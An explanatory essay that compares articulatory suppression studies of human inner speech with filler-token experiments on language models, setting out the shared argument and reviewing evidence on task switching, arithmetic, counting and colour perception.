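# Blocking Inner Speech and Replacing Reasoning with Filler Tokens: Two Ways to Test Whether Words Matter

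## What inner speech and reasoning text are, and the argument both experiments rest on

Many people talk silently to themselves while solving problems, and large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, tend to do better on hard questions when they write out steps before answering. Neither fact shows whether the words themselves help. A person might reach the answer by a wordless process and merely narrate it, and a model might benefit from the extra processing it does while writing, whatever it writes. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied this question in people by having them repeat an irrelevant word, which keeps the speech system busy. AI researchers have studied it in models since 2023 by replacing the written steps with meaningless text, such as a row of dots.

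A person adding 48 + 37 + 26 in their head might silently say "eighty-five" after the first addition, hold on to that number, and then add 26. In an articulatory suppression experiment, the same person repeats "the, the, the" while working on the sum. If accuracy falls more than it does when the person taps a foot instead, the experimenter concludes that silent words were helping.

A language model given the same sum can write "48 + 37 = 85, and 85 + 26 = 111" before answering. In a filler-token experiment, the researcher replaces those steps with a fixed string, such as thirty dots, and the model has to answer immediately after it. If the model does as well as it did with the written steps, it apparently did not need their content.

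The two methods come from separate literatures, and no study seems to have used both, but the reasoning behind them is almost the same. Following it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### Inner speech and working memory

Inner speech is silently talking to oneself. In *Inner Speech*, the psychologists Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) define it as the experience of language without audible articulation, though they concede that this is too simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) adds that it occurs in a natural language, such as English or American Sign Language, so it differs from any innate "language of thought" the mind may also use.

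Inner speech can be expanded or condensed. Expanded inner speech keeps the sound and grammar of spoken language, as in "If I leave at five I'll miss the worst of the traffic." Condensed inner speech might shorten that to "five", or to something with hardly any sound. In Fernyhough's account, people use the condensed form by default and shift to the expanded form under stress or when a task is hard. In *Inner Speech*, a later encyclopedia entry, Fernyhough (2026) considers it likely that some people have no inner speech, though current methods probably could not identify them.

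Some philosophers hold that inner speech expresses thoughts formed elsewhere, others that it helps people think, and others that some episodes of inner speech are themselves thoughts. These views can be combined, but they imply different experimental results. If inner speech only expresses thoughts that already exist, blocking it should have little effect on performance. If it helps people think, blocking it should impair performance on some tasks, most plausibly those that require keeping an intermediate result in mind.

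People keep results in working memory, which Alan Baddeley's *Working memory* (1992) describes as a brain system that temporarily stores and manipulates information during complex tasks. They use it, for example, to remember directions while walking through an unfamiliar building. In the model that Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974, a controller of attention draws on two short-term stores, one for visual and spatial material and one, the phonological loop, for verbal material. Baddeley and Hitch's *The phonological loop as a buffer store* describes the loop as a store whose contents fade within seconds, plus a rehearsal process that refreshes them by repeating them, aloud or silently. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, by De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues (2026), gives the example of someone who receives a security code by text message and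 repeats it silently until the online payment goes through.

Part of the evidence for the loop is that long words are harder to remember. People recalled sequences of five unrelated words about 90% of the time when the words had one syllable and about 50% when they had five syllables. This fits the idea that people refresh the list by pronouncing it, but other explanations have not been ruled out.

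Inner speech includes more than the phonological loop, since Alderson-Day and Fernyhough treat silent rehearsal as only one kind of it. Articulatory suppression acts most directly on rehearsal. But when people suppress articulation while seeing digits on a screen, the number they can hold drops by only about two, so they evidently have some other way of keeping the rest.

### Tokens, layers and written reasoning

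A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), a dot with its space was one token, while the numeral 5 in a counting sequence was two. Each token takes up one position in the text.

The model processes each position through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, mixes in numbers from earlier positions (this is called attention), and passes the result up. Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights, has 94 layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model produces one token at the end of each pass, so a three-token answer takes three passes.

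The numbers at a given position and layer are called the hidden state. They do not appear in the text, though researchers can sometimes decode them. Brauer and colleagues asked models for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, with dots between the question and the answer. In one example, they recovered the two addends, 77 and 35, and their total, 112, from the hidden states at the dots.

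Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In a multiple-choice question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model writes that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and picks that option.

Filler tokens replace reasoning text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) use "irrelevant" to mean that the same fixed sequence appears for every question, so it cannot carry information about any one of them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the model's layers still compute at every filler dot, and that later positions can use the results.

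Written reasoning can carry a result from a model's later layers back to its lowest layer, which fixed dots cannot do. When a model writes "85", it takes that token as input at the lowest layer on the next pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in a transformer, the standard design for language models, writing a token is the only route from later layers to earlier ones. Hidden states travel only to higher layers and later positions.

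### Content, vehicle and computation

The content of a word or thought is what it is about. "Cat" and the French "chat" have the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares content to what a newspaper article contains, rather than what a bucket contains. The vehicle is the medium that carries the content. The intermediate result 85 could be carried by silent English words, silent French words, digits on a page, a mental picture of those digits or a model's hidden state.

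Both experiments interfere with what carries the content, speech in one case and text in the other, to draw a conclusion about the content itself. That inference is less direct than it looks. The philosopher Wade Munroe considers a person who carries a six in mental arithmetic by silently repeating "six". On Baddeley's model, as Munroe reads it, working memory holds only the sound, and the person has to interpret it as a number again to use it. Suppressing inner speech would then remove the stored sound, and the person would lose the number only as a consequence.

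We also have to distinguish words from computation, the processing that goes on while a person or model produces them. For people, this means time and mental effort. Someone who silently says "eighty-five" also spends a moment on the problem and gives it some attention. For models, it means the number of positions between question and answer, which sets how many extra hidden states the model can compute, and serial depth. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the tungsten question, the two look-ups can happen at the same time but the addition needs both results, so the three steps have a serial depth of two. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that the length of the chain a standard transformer can run without writing anything down is proportional to its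 number of layers. The model can continue the chain by writing a step out and reading it back in.

### Removing a part to learn what it does

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. In the study of memory, the first evidence of this kind came from people with injuries. Baddeley and Hitch describe patients who could repeat back at most two digits, yet had normal long-term memory and few problems in daily life. This was hard to reconcile with the theory of the time, which treated short-term storage as the gateway to everything else. Baddeley and Hitch had no access to such patients, so they imitated the deficit in healthy people by making them hold digits in mind while they reasoned. When people held up to eight digits, they took as much as 50% longer, but their error rate stayed at about 5%.

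You can rarely remove a part without adding something. Repeating "the" to suppress inner speech removes some of it but also adds a second task, which hurts performance on most things. In the low-interactivity condition of a mental arithmetic study, *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, people got 56.0% of additions right without suppression and 26.9% with it. Comparing suppression only with silence cannot separate the effect of the missing words from the strain of doing two things at once.

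This is why researchers use a matched control, a condition that shares everything with the ablation except the removal of the part in question. De Livio and colleagues advise comparing suppression with a different secondary task that is about as demanding. Foot tapping is a common non-verbal control. An effect is selective if performance drops more under suppression than under tapping, or drops only in the condition thought to need words. *Separability of active semantic and phonological maintenance in verbal working memory* reports a selective effect. Suppression disrupted people's recognition of nonwords (strings that sound like words but mean nothing), while tapping did no measurable harm in two experiments. In another experiment, tapping in the gaps between items did disrupt recognition, so a control can also impair performance, depending on its timing.

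### The four premises

With these terms in place, the shared argument runs as follows.

1. The replacement keeps the words out. The person repeating "the" cannot silently say "eighty-five", and the model with dots has no written "85" to read.
2. The replacement leaves the rest of the computation intact. The person has as much time and effort to spend on the sum as under the control task, and the model has as many positions and as long a chain of steps as it had with written reasoning.
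3. The replacement has no effects of its own beyond those the control also has. Repeating a word is no more distracting than tapping, and a row of dots neither confuses the model nor prompts it to behave differently.
4. The subject does not turn to another method. The person does not start picturing the digits in columns, and the model does not switch to some procedure that manages without written steps.

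If all four hold, the loss in performance measures what verbal content contributes.

If premise 1 or 4 fails, the measured loss will be too small, because the words were still there or something else replaced them. If premise 2 fails, the loss will be too large, because part of it comes from missing time, effort or serial depth. If premise 3 fails, the error can go in either direction, because a distracting replacement increases the loss and a helpful one hides some of it. So concluding from a lack of loss that the words do nothing depends mostly on premises 1 and 4, while attributing a large loss to the words depends mostly on premises 2 and 3.

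### Different baselines

The two experiments do not measure their losses from the same starting points.

| Condition | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Words available | Quiet | Written reasoning |
| Words replaced | Articulatory suppression | Filler tokens |
| Words available, second task added | Tapping | No usual counterpart |
| No words and no room to work | No usual counterpart | Immediate answer |

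The total loss of accuracy in the human experiment has two parts. Accuracy in quiet minus accuracy under tapping is the loss from doing any second task. Accuracy under tapping minus accuracy under suppression is the selective effect, and only this part is evidence about words.

The model experiment has a floor that the human one lacks. In the immediate-answer condition the model gets neither reasoning nor filler and must reply at once; for people a strict deadline would come closest. The total benefit of written reasoning then splits as well:

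written reasoning − immediate answer = (written reasoning − filler) + (filler − immediate answer)

The last term is the filler gain. Under the four premises, the term before it is the part due to content. On a set of algebra word problems, Lanham and colleagues' model scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it. It did no better with dots than when it answered immediately, so the whole 15-point gain would be due to content. Newer models can benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a December 2025 post by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics with filler before its answer, a filler gain of 6 points. Without a score for written reasoning on the same problems, we can't tell how much content would add.

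Because of these baselines, a result of zero has opposite implications in the two fields. A selective effect of zero suggests that people did not need inner speech for the task. If the filler gain is zero, the extra positions were probably useless to the model, so any benefit from written reasoning has to come from something the dots lack.

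## How an articulatory suppression experiment works

To find a selective effect, an experimenter needs two versions of a task that are nearly identical, except that people should need words for only one. Task switching, in which people alternate between two simple jobs, offers such a pair. In *The role of inner speech in task switching*, Emerson and Miyake (2003) ran four experiments in which people switched between arithmetic operations, and later researchers have copied their design.

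### The main task

*Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching* (Laurent, Millot and colleagues, 2016) uses an adapted version of a task in which participants work down lists of two-digit numbers. In this version, they add 3 to every number on one list, subtract 3 from every number on another, and alternate on a third, adding 3 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. For 47, 62, 35 and 81, the correct answers are 50, 65, 38 and 84 on the adding list, and 50, 59, 38 and 78 on the alternating list.

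The individual sums are no harder on the alternating list, but people have to change operation each time and know which operation is due. They take longer on it than on the pure lists, which use one operation throughout. Psychologists call the extra time the switch cost. Emerson and Miyake gave people the lists on paper and timed them with a stopwatch. Laurent and colleagues used a computer that showed 28 numbers per list, one at a time, and timed every answer in milliseconds.

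The experimenter also varies how much help people get. In one condition, a plus or minus sign appears beside each number. In the other, there is no sign, so participants have to remember the pattern and their place in it. Someone who has just turned 62 into 59 has to remember that this was a subtraction and that an addition comes next. Emerson and Miyake also tried colours as cues, which people still have to translate into an operation.

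### The repeated syllable, the tapping and the quiet condition

People do the lists in silence, while tapping a foot, and while repeating something aloud. Emerson and Miyake's participants repeated "a-b-c". Participants in other task-switching studies have said "the", "da" or "Tuesday", or recited the days of the week or the months of the year. The aim is to occupy the speech system and as little else as possible, so the words need to be easy to say without much thought.

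Gaillard, Destrebecqz and Cleeremans (2012) describe the procedure in detail in *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge*, which studied a different main task. A metronome beat 80 times a minute. While doing the main task, one group said "ba-ba-ba" on each beat and another tapped their dominant foot. The experimenter demonstrated this second task beforehand, let participants practise it, and reminded anyone who fell behind. A third group did the main task alone, with the metronome running so that all three groups heard the same noise.

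Researchers fix the rate and monitor the speech because people might otherwise slow their syllables when the main task gets hard, which is when inner speech would be most useful to them. Some researchers also check afterwards. In one experiment in *Investigating the role of verbal templates in contingent capture by color*, they recorded both the speech (the syllable "fi", at 60 beats a minute) and the foot tapping, then checked the recordings for accuracy.

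Articulatory suppression experiments have no standard procedure. De Livio and colleagues reviewed 147 studies from the past decade and found that researchers differ in which syllable they use, how fast people repeat it, whether people speak, whisper or only mouth it, and whether anyone monitors them. These choices can affect the result. Repeating a syllable twice a second takes more working memory than repeating it once a second, and repeating "ba-be-bi-bo-bu" takes more than repeating "the". When people mouth the syllable or say it only in their heads, the experimenter cannot verify that they are doing it properly.

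The quiet condition shows how people perform undisturbed. The tapping condition shows how much a wordless second task slows them down, assuming tapping is about as demanding as speaking.

### Calculating the effect

The experiment measures how long each list takes, and the calculation takes three subtractions. This table illustrates it with invented figures, in seconds per list. The times for the two pure lists are averaged.

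| Condition | Pure lists | Alternating list | Switch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign, quiet | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| No sign, tapping | 63 | 76 | 13 |
| No sign, suppression | 64 | 88 | 24 |
| Sign, quiet | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Sign, tapping | 63 | 70 | 7 |
| Sign, suppression | 64 | 73 | 9 |

The switch cost in each row is the time for the alternating list minus the time for the pure lists. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that slows all arithmetic equally. For example, suppression adds 4 seconds to the pure lists, and those 4 seconds do not count as evidence about whether words matter.

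Next we subtract the switch cost under tapping from the switch cost under suppression. In the condition without a sign, this gives 24 − 13 = 11 seconds, which is the selective effect. If alternating were harder to combine with any second task, tapping would also have raised the switch cost, but it barely did.

With a sign, the same subtraction gives 9 − 7 = 2 seconds. Finally, subtracting one selective effect from the other gives 11 − 2 = 9 seconds, the part of the slowdown that depends on people having to remember for themselves which operation is due.

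The calculation assumes that delays add up, but they might multiply instead. Suppose suppression made people 10% slower at everything. The pure lists would go from 60 to 66 seconds and the alternating list from 72 to 79.2, so the switch cost would rise from 12 to 13.2 seconds even though the increase had nothing to do with words. Such proportional slowing would be a serious worry if the selective effect were small, but it isn't in the invented data, where suppression slows the pure lists by about 7% and the alternating list without signs by 22%.

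### Why the missing sign matters

In Emerson and Miyake's first experiment, suppression greatly increased switch costs. Each of the other three experiments tested whether the size of this effect depended on one feature of the task: the type of cue, the difficulty of the tasks, or the number of tasks people switched between. Only the type of cue made a difference.

Suppression should have been more disruptive with harder tasks if it worked by using up effort, and with more rules if people used inner speech to hold the whole set of rules in mind. Emerson and Miyake found neither effect, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. They concluded that people silently name the upcoming task to bring it to mind, using inner speech as an "internal self-cuing device". In an undergraduate thesis, Wynn writes that the words are probably "plus", "minus", "plus".

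On this account, a printed plus sign serves the same purpose as silently saying "plus", so someone who can see the sign does only slightly worse when their speech is occupied. The type of sign should also matter, and Laurent and colleagues report that arithmetic symbols reduced the effect of suppression more than colours did, presumably because a colour does not name the operation.

This also helps to separate information from the means of carrying it. A printed sign is not speech, yet it makes up for much of what people lose under suppression. So they were missing the information that an addition was due, which either inner speech or a mark on paper can carry.

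Other researchers have replicated the pattern. In *Effect of articulatory suppression on task-switching performance* (2004), suppression raised switch costs above those in both the quiet and tapping conditions in two experiments without cues, but had no effect on them in two experiments with cues. In *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals* (2004), Miyake, Emerson and colleagues presented tasks in random order, with a cue indicating each one. People had no sequence to keep track of, so inner speech could help only by turning the cue into a rule.

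### Changing over or keeping track

The name "switch cost" is a little misleading. Every item on a strictly alternating list requires a change of operation, so researchers can't tell from the list alone whether answers are slow because switching takes time or because it takes effort to keep two operations and their order in mind.

Laurent and colleagues separated the mixing cost from the switching cost by using a list on which people added twice, subtracted twice, and so on, without suppression. Their 23 participants took an average of 2,167 milliseconds per answer on pure lists. On the mixed list they took 2,498 milliseconds when the operation was the same as the one before, and 2,662 when it changed. The mixing cost is the extra 331 milliseconds people took on the mixed list even when the operation stayed the same. The switching cost in the narrow sense is the further 164 milliseconds they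 took when it changed. A strictly alternating list would show only the combined difference of about 495 milliseconds.

In *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations*, Kray, Gaspard and colleagues (2013) conclude that suppression mostly increases mixing costs rather than narrow switching costs. If so, inner speech helps people remember which rule applies but does little to help them switch between rules. That fits the idea of self-cuing, but their evidence includes Emerson and Miyake's experiments, which used strictly alternating lists and so cannot support the distinction between the two costs.

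Laurent and colleagues also looked for inner speech directly, by recording electrical activity from muscles around the larynx while people were free to talk to themselves. In an experiment with 32 students, alternating lists produced more of this activity than pure lists, and the increase was about twice as large without signs (2.20 units) as with them (1.07). But the experiment with mixed lists showed no effect of signs.

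Another weakness of the measure is that it adds up the signal over the whole time a person takes to answer, so slow answers score higher even if the muscles are no more active. In the mixed-list experiment, dividing the average signal by the average time gives about 4.6 units per second on pure lists, 4.6 on repeated operations and 4.5 on changed ones. So the muscles were active for longer on the mixed list but no more strongly, and the recordings add little to what the response times already show.

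### A harder verbal task

Baddeley, Chincotta and Adlam (2001) used lists of additions and subtractions two years before Emerson and Miyake, in the seven experiments of *Working memory and the control of action*. Suppression slowed people mainly on the alternating lists, while more demanding second tasks slowed them on the pure lists as well.

One of the demanding tasks was to say letters in random order. This is harder than it sounds because you have to remember what you said recently and avoid reciting the alphabet or a familiar abbreviation. Another demanding task was a spoken version of the trails test, in which people alternate between two familiar sequences. Both tasks slowed people more on the alternating lists than on the pure ones.

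Saying random letters and repeating "the" both keep the mouth busy, so the difference between their effects has to come from the extra thinking that random letters require. Random letters slowed plain addition, but repeating "the" had little effect on it, so plain addition evidently takes some attention but not much inner speech. Alternating without help seems to take both attention and inner speech.

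An experimenter who tested only random letters would find that a verbal task impaired arithmetic, and might wrongly conclude that people add in words. Baddeley and colleagues could rule that out for the pure lists because they also tested an easier verbal task for comparison.

### Where the method comes from

Psychologists developed suppression to study short-term memory. Murray used it in 1967, and after Baddeley and Hitch proposed their model of working memory in 1974, it became the usual way to disable the phonological loop. The phonological similarity effect provides the clearest evidence that suppression does this.

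People remember a list of similar-sounding words, such as "cap, can, cat, map", less well than a list of words that sound different, such as "pen, cow, day, bus". This suggests that they hold the words in memory by their sound and mix up the ones that sound alike. When the list is printed, people have to supply the sounds themselves by silently saying the words. Suppression should stop them from doing this, so they should remember fewer words overall, but similar-sounding words should no longer be harder to remember than different-sounding ones.

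Camos, Mora and Barrouillet (2013), in *Phonological similarity effect in complex span task*, report three experiments that compared the effect of speaking with the effect of distraction. In a complex span task, people memorise a list while doing short tasks between the items. The researchers varied how much attention these tasks took and whether people had to speak during them. Recall fell when the tasks took more attention and when people had to speak, but only speaking made the similarity effect disappear.

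In an invented example, people in the easy condition might recall 70% of the different-sounding words and 60% of the similar ones. With more demanding work in between, they might recall 55% and 45%, so the 10-point gap remains. Under suppression, they might recall 50% of each, so the gap disappears.

The disappearance of the gap is stronger evidence than a drop in performance. A distracted person should do worse on both lists, and it's hard to see why distraction alone would make confusable words as easy as distinct ones. The gap could also disappear if people remembered almost nothing, because two scores near zero can't differ by much. But the attention-demanding work also lowered recall, and the gap remained.

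Suppression often fails to remove the similarity effect when people hear the list instead of reading it, as De Livio and colleagues note. In Baddeley and Hitch's model, spoken words enter the phonological store without the listener having to say them, so suppression keeps people from refreshing the words but not from storing them. An experimenter who reads the problems aloud may therefore supply some of the verbal material that suppression is supposed to keep out.

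Memory researchers now also use suppression as a precaution when they are testing memory for colours or shapes rather than suppression itself. Participants might silently name what they see ("red, blue, green") and remember the names, so researchers have them repeat a syllable to prevent it. According to De Livio and colleagues, researchers tend to describe suppression in less detail when they use it this way. The precaution works only if suppression prevents naming, which these studies generally assume.

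### Other kinds of verbal interference

Repeating a syllable is the most common form of verbal interference, but researchers also use three others. Each occupies a different part of language and needs its own kind of non-verbal control.

| Method | What the person does | What it mainly occupies | Possible non-verbal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable repetition | Says "the" over and over | Speech movements | Tapping a foot |
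| Shadowing | Repeats a recording of speech while it plays | Listening and speaking | Clapping along to a changing rhythm |
| Verbal memory load | Holds a list of digits or words until the main task is over | Storage and rehearsal of words | Holding a visual pattern in mind |
| Verbal judgment | Decides, for example, whether two words rhyme | Word sounds or meanings, and decision-making | Deciding whether two shapes match |

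People can soon repeat "the" without thinking about it, but to shadow a news bulletin they have to keep listening, because they don't know which word is coming next. They also take in a stream of meaningful words. Shadowing therefore probably leaves less room for inner speech than repeating a syllable does, but it also takes more attention away from the main task. If people do worse on that task while shadowing, it is harder to tell whether the loss of inner speech is the cause.

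A verbal memory load leaves the mouth free. Someone holding "7, 5, 3" can rehearse the digits, briefly use inner speech on the main task, and then go back to rehearsing. A short list may block very little inner speech, and a long one adds the strain of trying not to forget it. An advantage is that the experimenter can ask for the digits at the end. If people did well on the main task but forgot the digits, they may have neglected the digits to protect their performance on the main task, which the experimenter couldn't tell from the main task score alone.

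Verbal judgments come at intervals, so people can use inner speech in the gaps. But these judgments can engage parts of language processing that repeating a syllable does not. Judging whether "pear" rhymes with "chair" requires the sounds of the words, and judging whether a pear is a fruit requires their meanings. Repeating "the" requires neither, so a person could in principle do it while thinking in highly condensed inner speech that has hardly any sound.

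## What blocking inner speech has shown, task by task

In *Verbal interference paradigms*, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2022) reviewed 101 papers that used one or more of four kinds of verbal interference. Syllable repetition was the most common (61 papers), followed by verbal memory loads (22), shadowing (13) and verbal judgments (6). Every paper had a control task or condition.

The control is essential because almost any second task impairs performance somewhat. In *Investigating the cognitive architecture of verbal fluency*, Dorchies, Muchembled and colleagues (2024) had 487 people list words beginning with a given letter or belonging to a given category while doing other tasks designed to interfere with speed, word meanings, word sounds or mental flexibility. All of these tasks reduced the number of words people produced.

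Nedergaard and colleagues therefore recorded whether each paper found a selective effect. The results varied a great deal between tasks.

| Main task | Papers | Papers with a selective effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between tasks | 16 | 16 |
| Mental arithmetic | 10 | 8 |
| Memory | 15 | Most |
| Working out what others believe (theory of mind) | 4 | 1 |
| Finding one's way and combining spatial cues | 12 | 2 |

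The other 44 papers covered categorisation, reasoning, noticing visual changes and controlling movement. Verbal interference tended to disrupt categorisation and memory when the items had obvious names. It had little specific effect on reasoning about shapes and patterns. Overall, people seem to need inner speech to rehearse something or remind themselves what to do. There is less evidence that they need it for the kinds of thought that some theories say are structured by language, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs.

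These counts give an experiment with 15 people as much weight as one with 150. A meta-analysis would instead combine the sizes of the effects and give more weight to precise studies. Some of the numbers also differ between the review's text and its table, so a difference of one or two papers means little.

All 16 task-switching papers found an effect, but this result is hard to interpret. If each paper had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all 16 would detect it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. So either the effect is large enough for almost any experiment to detect, or some experiments that found no effect were never published. Emerson and Miyake found large effects, which makes the first explanation plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

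Low scores can also mislead, because experiments can miss a real effect. Suppose inner speech helps people find their way a little, and each of the 12 experiments had a 30% chance of detecting this. There would then be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer detected it. For these reasons, the individual experiments are more informative than the totals.

### Pushing oneself

In task switching, people use inner speech to remind themselves which rule comes next. They may also use it to keep themselves going when there is nothing to remember. Nedergaard, Christensen and Wallentin later tested this by asking physically active people to do one-minute sprints on an exercise bike.

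In the first experiment, 49 people cycled while remembering six letters and numbers (the verbal load), while remembering where six letters and numbers had appeared on a grid (the spatial load), or with nothing to remember. They covered less distance with the verbal load than with no load, but the difference between the verbal and spatial loads was not statistically significant. The two loads were also badly matched, since people typically remembered all six characters but only three of the six locations.

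The second experiment used tasks that kept people busy throughout the sprint. Fifty participants either listened to nonsense words or watched coloured shapes, and had to notice when an item matched the one two places earlier. This time they cycled more slowly with the words than with the shapes, by 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect. This suggests that people use inner speech to push themselves. However, the tasks also differed in whether people listened or looked, and people who said they talked to themselves more during exercise were not affected more.

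### Arithmetic and counting

To add 47 and 38 in your head, you might start with 7 + 8 = 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1. You then add the 1 to the 4 and the 3 to get 8 tens, which makes the answer 85. While working on the tens, you have to remember the 4 and the 3 from the original problem, the 5 you kept and the 1 you carried. Similarly, to subtract 27 from 52, you borrow a ten to get 12 − 7 = 5, and then have to remember that only four tens are left.

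Carrying and borrowing give people more to hold in mind while they work on the next step. Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe reported in 2007 that people relied more on the phonological loop when a subtraction required more borrowing or a multiplication required more carrying. People also relied more on attention, so if blocking inner speech hurts performance on these problems, that is evidence about words only if the blocking task and the comparison task demand about the same attention.

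Fürst and Hitch found in 2000 that suppression impaired the addition of three-digit numbers when people saw the numbers only briefly, but not when the numbers stayed in view. Evidently people had been using inner speech to remember the problem, and didn't need to when they could see it. The printed plus and minus signs in the task-switching experiments had much the same effect as keeping the numbers in view.

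People may also store some arithmetic facts in words, as children who recite their times tables presumably do. *Representation of Multiplication Facts* tested this with a task that requires no multiplication. People see three numbers and decide whether the middle one is exactly halfway between the others. They tend to be faster when all three come from the same times table, such as 21, 24 and 27. The study tested how suppression changed this advantage and found evidence that multiplication facts are partly verbal.

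Counting allows a more informative test because we know what people do when they can't count. They estimate, as infants and many animals do, and their estimates become less precise as the number of objects grows. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) measured how often people were right and used this pattern to find out how they reached their answers.

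They measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a person's answers divided by the average answer. When people estimate, it stays about the same for all quantities. For example, if someone's estimates of 5 objects have a standard deviation of 0.7, their estimates of 10 objects will have one of about 1.4, and the coefficient is 0.14 both times. When people count and occasionally skip a number, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the quantity, so the coefficient falls as the quantity increases.

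In the first experiment, 35 English speakers repeated radio news aloud as it played, while an experimenter set out 4 to 12 spools of thread. They then had to put down the same number of balloons. Frank's team had already given these tasks to the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers.

When they could place one balloon beside each spool, the English speakers were right 91% of the time and the Pirahã 96%. Accuracy fell to 54% and 32% when the experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup. The coefficient of variation in that task was flat in both groups, which indicates that they were estimating. So without using number words, people can understand that two sets match exactly, but they have trouble remembering an exact quantity.

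The groups differed when the spools were laid out in a row and then hidden. The English speakers were right 84% of the time and the Pirahã 43%. Some English speakers said they had mentally divided the row into small groups, and some had tried to count despite the shadowing. Premise 4 fails here, because people who could not easily count found another way to do the task.

The first experiment had no quiet condition because pilot tests suggested that educated adults would make almost no mistakes in one. In the second, 15 people did the cup task while shadowing at different stages. They were right 66% of the time when they shadowed only while the spools went into the cup, 87% when they shadowed only while putting down balloons, and 53% when they shadowed throughout. So people needed words most when they were first working out the number. Once they had counted the spools, they could often put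 down the same number of balloons while repeating the news.

Shadowing is demanding, so these results could still reflect distraction. In the third experiment, Frank and colleagues compared a verbal memory load with a spatial one, and matched their difficulty for each of 24 students. The students memorised either a string of consonants or a sequence of squares on a grid, searched for an L among Ts, and then recalled what they had memorised. The sequences got longer after correct answers and shorter after mistakes, until the students performed equally well with both loads. The final loads averaged 5.3 consonants and 5.0 squares.

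Participants then held sequences of that length in mind while watching dots flash one at a time, and had to reproduce the number of dots. They were right 86% of the time with the spatial load and 72% with the verbal load, a selective effect of 14 percentage points that grew with the number of dots. As the number of dots increased, the coefficient of variation fell with the spatial load, as it should if people are counting, but stayed flat with the verbal load.

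This analysis excluded every trial on which a student recalled the load incorrectly, 37% of trials with the spatial load and 58% with the verbal one. Excluding so many trials, and more from one condition than the other, could have biased the comparison, but Frank and colleagues found the same pattern when they included all the trials. The two loads had been equally compatible with searching for an L, yet students forgot the consonants more often than the squares when they had to keep track of dots. This suggests that counting and remembering consonants compete for the same resource.

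This is some of the best evidence that people use words to think, because the students got worse and also switched to a different method. But it shows only that these students depended on number words, because people can also keep an exact count with a tally or an abacus, and those trained on an abacus can learn to picture one.

### Russian blues

Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this distinction affects how quickly people can tell shades apart.

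Participants saw one coloured square above two others and had to choose the lower square that matched it. All three squares stayed on the screen, so there was almost nothing to remember. The shades came from a series of 20 blues, and the wrong answer was either two or four steps away from the right one. At the end, each person sorted the 20 blues into light and dark, which showed where they drew the line between the two.

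They did the task under three conditions: with no second task, while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and while remembering which four squares of a grid were black. In a separate test without the colour task, people had remembered the numbers and grids equally well. The table gives the average response times, in milliseconds, of 21 Russian and 21 English speakers for shades two steps apart.

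| Second task | Russian speakers, across the boundary | Russian speakers, same side | Russian speakers' advantage across the boundary | English speakers' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 | 14 |
| Grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 | 11 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 | 3 |

Russian speakers were faster when the two shades had different names, and they kept this advantage while remembering the grid but lost it while rehearsing digits. The advantage was 108 milliseconds with the grid and −65 milliseconds with the digits, a difference of 173 milliseconds. Nearly all of this difference came from trials where the names differed. Compared with remembering the grid, rehearsing digits made people 163 milliseconds slower on those trials and 10 milliseconds faster when the names were the same. General distraction should have slowed people on both kinds of trial.

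English speakers placed the boundary between light and dark blue in almost the same place, but had no clear advantage when comparing shades from opposite sides of it. Neither group had an advantage when the shades were four steps apart, so the names seem to matter only for difficult comparisons.

Language could affect colour vision in two ways. Years of using two words for blue might permanently sharpen a person's perception near the boundary, or the words might come to mind and help during each comparison. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that interference can distinguish these possibilities, because rehearsing a number should not undo years of perceptual learning. On that reasoning, these results indicate that the Russian speakers were using the words as they looked at the squares, though not necessarily on purpose.

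With no second task, Russian speakers were faster when the shades had different names, but they were also less accurate (87% correct, against 93% when the shades had the same name), so they may simply have been less careful. Winawer and colleagues reply that this can't explain why the digit and grid conditions differed, because the accuracy gap was much the same in both. That is a reasonable defence of the selective effect, but the lower accuracy still makes the 124-millisecond advantage with no second task less convincing.

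Some related findings have failed to replicate. Winawer and colleagues cited two studies in which colour names affected visual search mainly in the right half of the visual field. Signals from that side go first to the left half of the brain, which handles most language processing in most people. In 2011, Witzel and Gegenfurtner could not reproduce the difference between the two sides. The same year, Brown, Lindsey and Guckes found that people searching for a coloured target did no better when the boundary between green and blue separated its colour from that of the other items.

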